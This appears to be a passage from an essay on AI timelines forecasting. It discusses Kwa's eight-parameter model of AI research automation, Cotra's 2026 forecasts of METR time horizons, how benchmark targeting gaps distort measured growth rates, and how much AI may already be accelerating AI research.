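Benchmark targeting is still a problem without the time horizon, because METR's estimate for Anthropic compares two growth rates of an index made of benchmark scores. For example, the index might grow at a rate of 1 in the earlier period and 1.9 in the recent one, with a widening gap between scores and real capability adding 0.2 to the measured rate. If the gap widened only in the recent period, the real speed-up is 1.7. If it widened at the same pace in both periods, the real rates are 0.8 and 1.7, and the real speed-up is about 2.1, which is more than the measured 1.9. A gap that grows steadily can therefore make an acceleration look smaller than it is.

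### A forecast without time horizons

In February Thomas Kwa published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, and doesn't use time horizons, which Kwa considered too poorly defined to determine how quickly the growth rate will change.

The model works in a loop. Researchers and computing power produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger fraction f of research tasks, following an S-curve:

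$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log(\text{effective compute}) - \log E)\big)$$

Here σ is the same logistic function as in METR's success curve, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation increases as models improve. People then concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so their labour counts for 1/(1 − f) times as much. It counts for twice as much when half the tasks are automated and ten times as much when 90% are. More effective labour produces better algorithms, which lead to further automation.

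Kwa assumed that algorithms improve fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year. With 1/v equal to 3, near the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 99% automation takes roughly a millionfold increase in effective compute, or a little over five years at that rate. The full model also includes the speed-up from automation and a later slowdown in the growth of computing power, and its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

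Kwa suggested time horizons as one way to estimate v in this model, perhaps with a correction for the difference between benchmark tasks and real ones. A constant correction would shift E, the level at which automation sets in. If the difference grew with each generation, the estimate of v would be too high, because part of the measured gain would exist only on benchmarks. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the two parameters that delay the date most are v and how quickly further improvements to algorithms get harder. The starting level of automation, which Kwa put between 25% and 50%, has only a modest effect.

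Even so, Kwa could push 99% automation beyond 2036 only by assuming both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty. Kwa expected any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

### Cotra's 2026 forecast

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile 15 hours and the 80th percentile 40 hours. This is a forecast of the measured trend, and it can already be compared with events.

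Cotra abandoned the forecast in March, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra gave more weight to the results behind that number. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

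In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours. Six more weeks at 3.6 months per doubling would bring that to about 35 hours by the end of December, inside the January range and far below the March guess. But METR had switched to harder tasks in the meantime. If horizons had grown at the same pace from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would have reached about 74 hours by 20 November and 96 by the end of the year, almost exactly the March guess. The two sets of results are consistent if the old suite gives horizons 2.7 times as long as the new one. If the 12 hours is replaced with the 7 hours 38 minutes that METR got for Claude Opus 4.6 after correcting for noisy task lengths, a factor of 1.7 is enough.

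Judging which of Cotra's forecasts was better would require running the same models on both suites. The January forecast looks right on the tasks METR now uses, and the March forecast may well have been right on the tasks Cotra had in mind. The change of suite may account for a factor of up to 2.7, but the choice of growth rate makes a larger difference over a year. Growth since January at the long-run pace would have given a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, while doubling every 89 days would have given about 85 hours, more than four times as much.

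Cotra also doubted that the time horizon would remain meaningful for much longer. A one-hour debugging task is hard to split between people, but a month-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces that a team can do in parallel. If large projects could be split up completely, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could also do projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since breaking a six-month project into clean pieces might itself be a two-month task. Even then, agents would need only a two-month horizon to do the six-month project. They would reach that horizon 1.6 doublings sooner, or nearly six months at the current pace, which is longer than the delay from a constant gap of one doubling.

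### When AI speeds up the research

All the dates in the table assume the underlying pace stays the same. If AI systems speed up AI research, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests they already do, agents could reach the targets early despite a targeting gap.

The pace would have to rise 1.4-fold to cancel the constant factor of two for the one-month target, and less than 1.2-fold for the one-year target. To cancel the growing gap, it would have to rise 2.2-fold for the one-month target and 1.7-fold for the one-year target. These increases would have to come on top of whatever help AI already gives, because the 3.6-month doubling time includes that help.

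A gradual increase may be more realistic than a jump. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year from now on (again an invented figure):

| Assumption about the gap | 167 hours, steady pace | 167 hours, pace doubling yearly | 2,000 hours, steady pace | 2,000 hours, pace doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 9.5 months | 7.5 | 22.4 | 14.4 |
| Constant factor of 2 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 26.0 | 15.9 |
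| Growing gap | 20.6 | 13.6 | 37.8 | 20.1 |

With acceleration, the growing-gap case reaches a one-year horizon in 20 months, compared with 22 for a plain extrapolation of the measured trend. The corrections also matter less because the extra doublings take less time. The growing gap delays the one-year target by about six months, rather than the 15 months it would without acceleration.

People disagree about whether so much acceleration is likely. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's progress has sped up but doubts that AI labour caused most of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an important cause, but not growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In one published model, doubling experimental compute relative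 to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

Tadepalli also reasons that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. An extra speed-up of 1.1 wouldn't cancel any of the corrections in the table, but one of 1.7 would cancel nearly all of them for the one-year target.

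Targeted training may itself contribute to the acceleration. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time needed to reach a month. METR's measured horizon is now in that range. In the growing-gap case, the underlying horizon is only 8.5 hours and takes another eight months to reach 27 hours. Automation could still come sooner, because much of AI research consists of tasks that developers train on, such as writing and debugging code, running experiments and making programs faster. The measured horizon is the better guide for those tasks, since skills that improve performance on them are useful even if they don't transfer elsewhere.

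OpenAI's goals show how this could happen. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Training models on well-defined research tasks makes them better interns whether or not they also get better at law or logistics.

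Kwa's model gives a rough estimate of how much this could speed up research. Suppose targeted training raises the share of research tasks that AI can do from 50% to 60%. The multiplier on human labour then rises from 2 to 2.5, an increase of a quarter. Computing power matters much more than labour in Kwa's model, so with labour's exponent at 0.2, near the middle of the range, algorithms improve about 5% faster. If labour and computing power mattered equally, as Cotra assumed when interpreting METR's Anthropic report, they would improve about 12% faster. The speedup lasts as long as the extra tasks stay automated, and faster research raises the underlying horizon as well as the measured one.

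However fast AI does its share of the tasks, it can make people's labour at most 2.5 times as productive until it can do some of the remaining 40%. Those tasks include judgements that a program can't easily grade. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.
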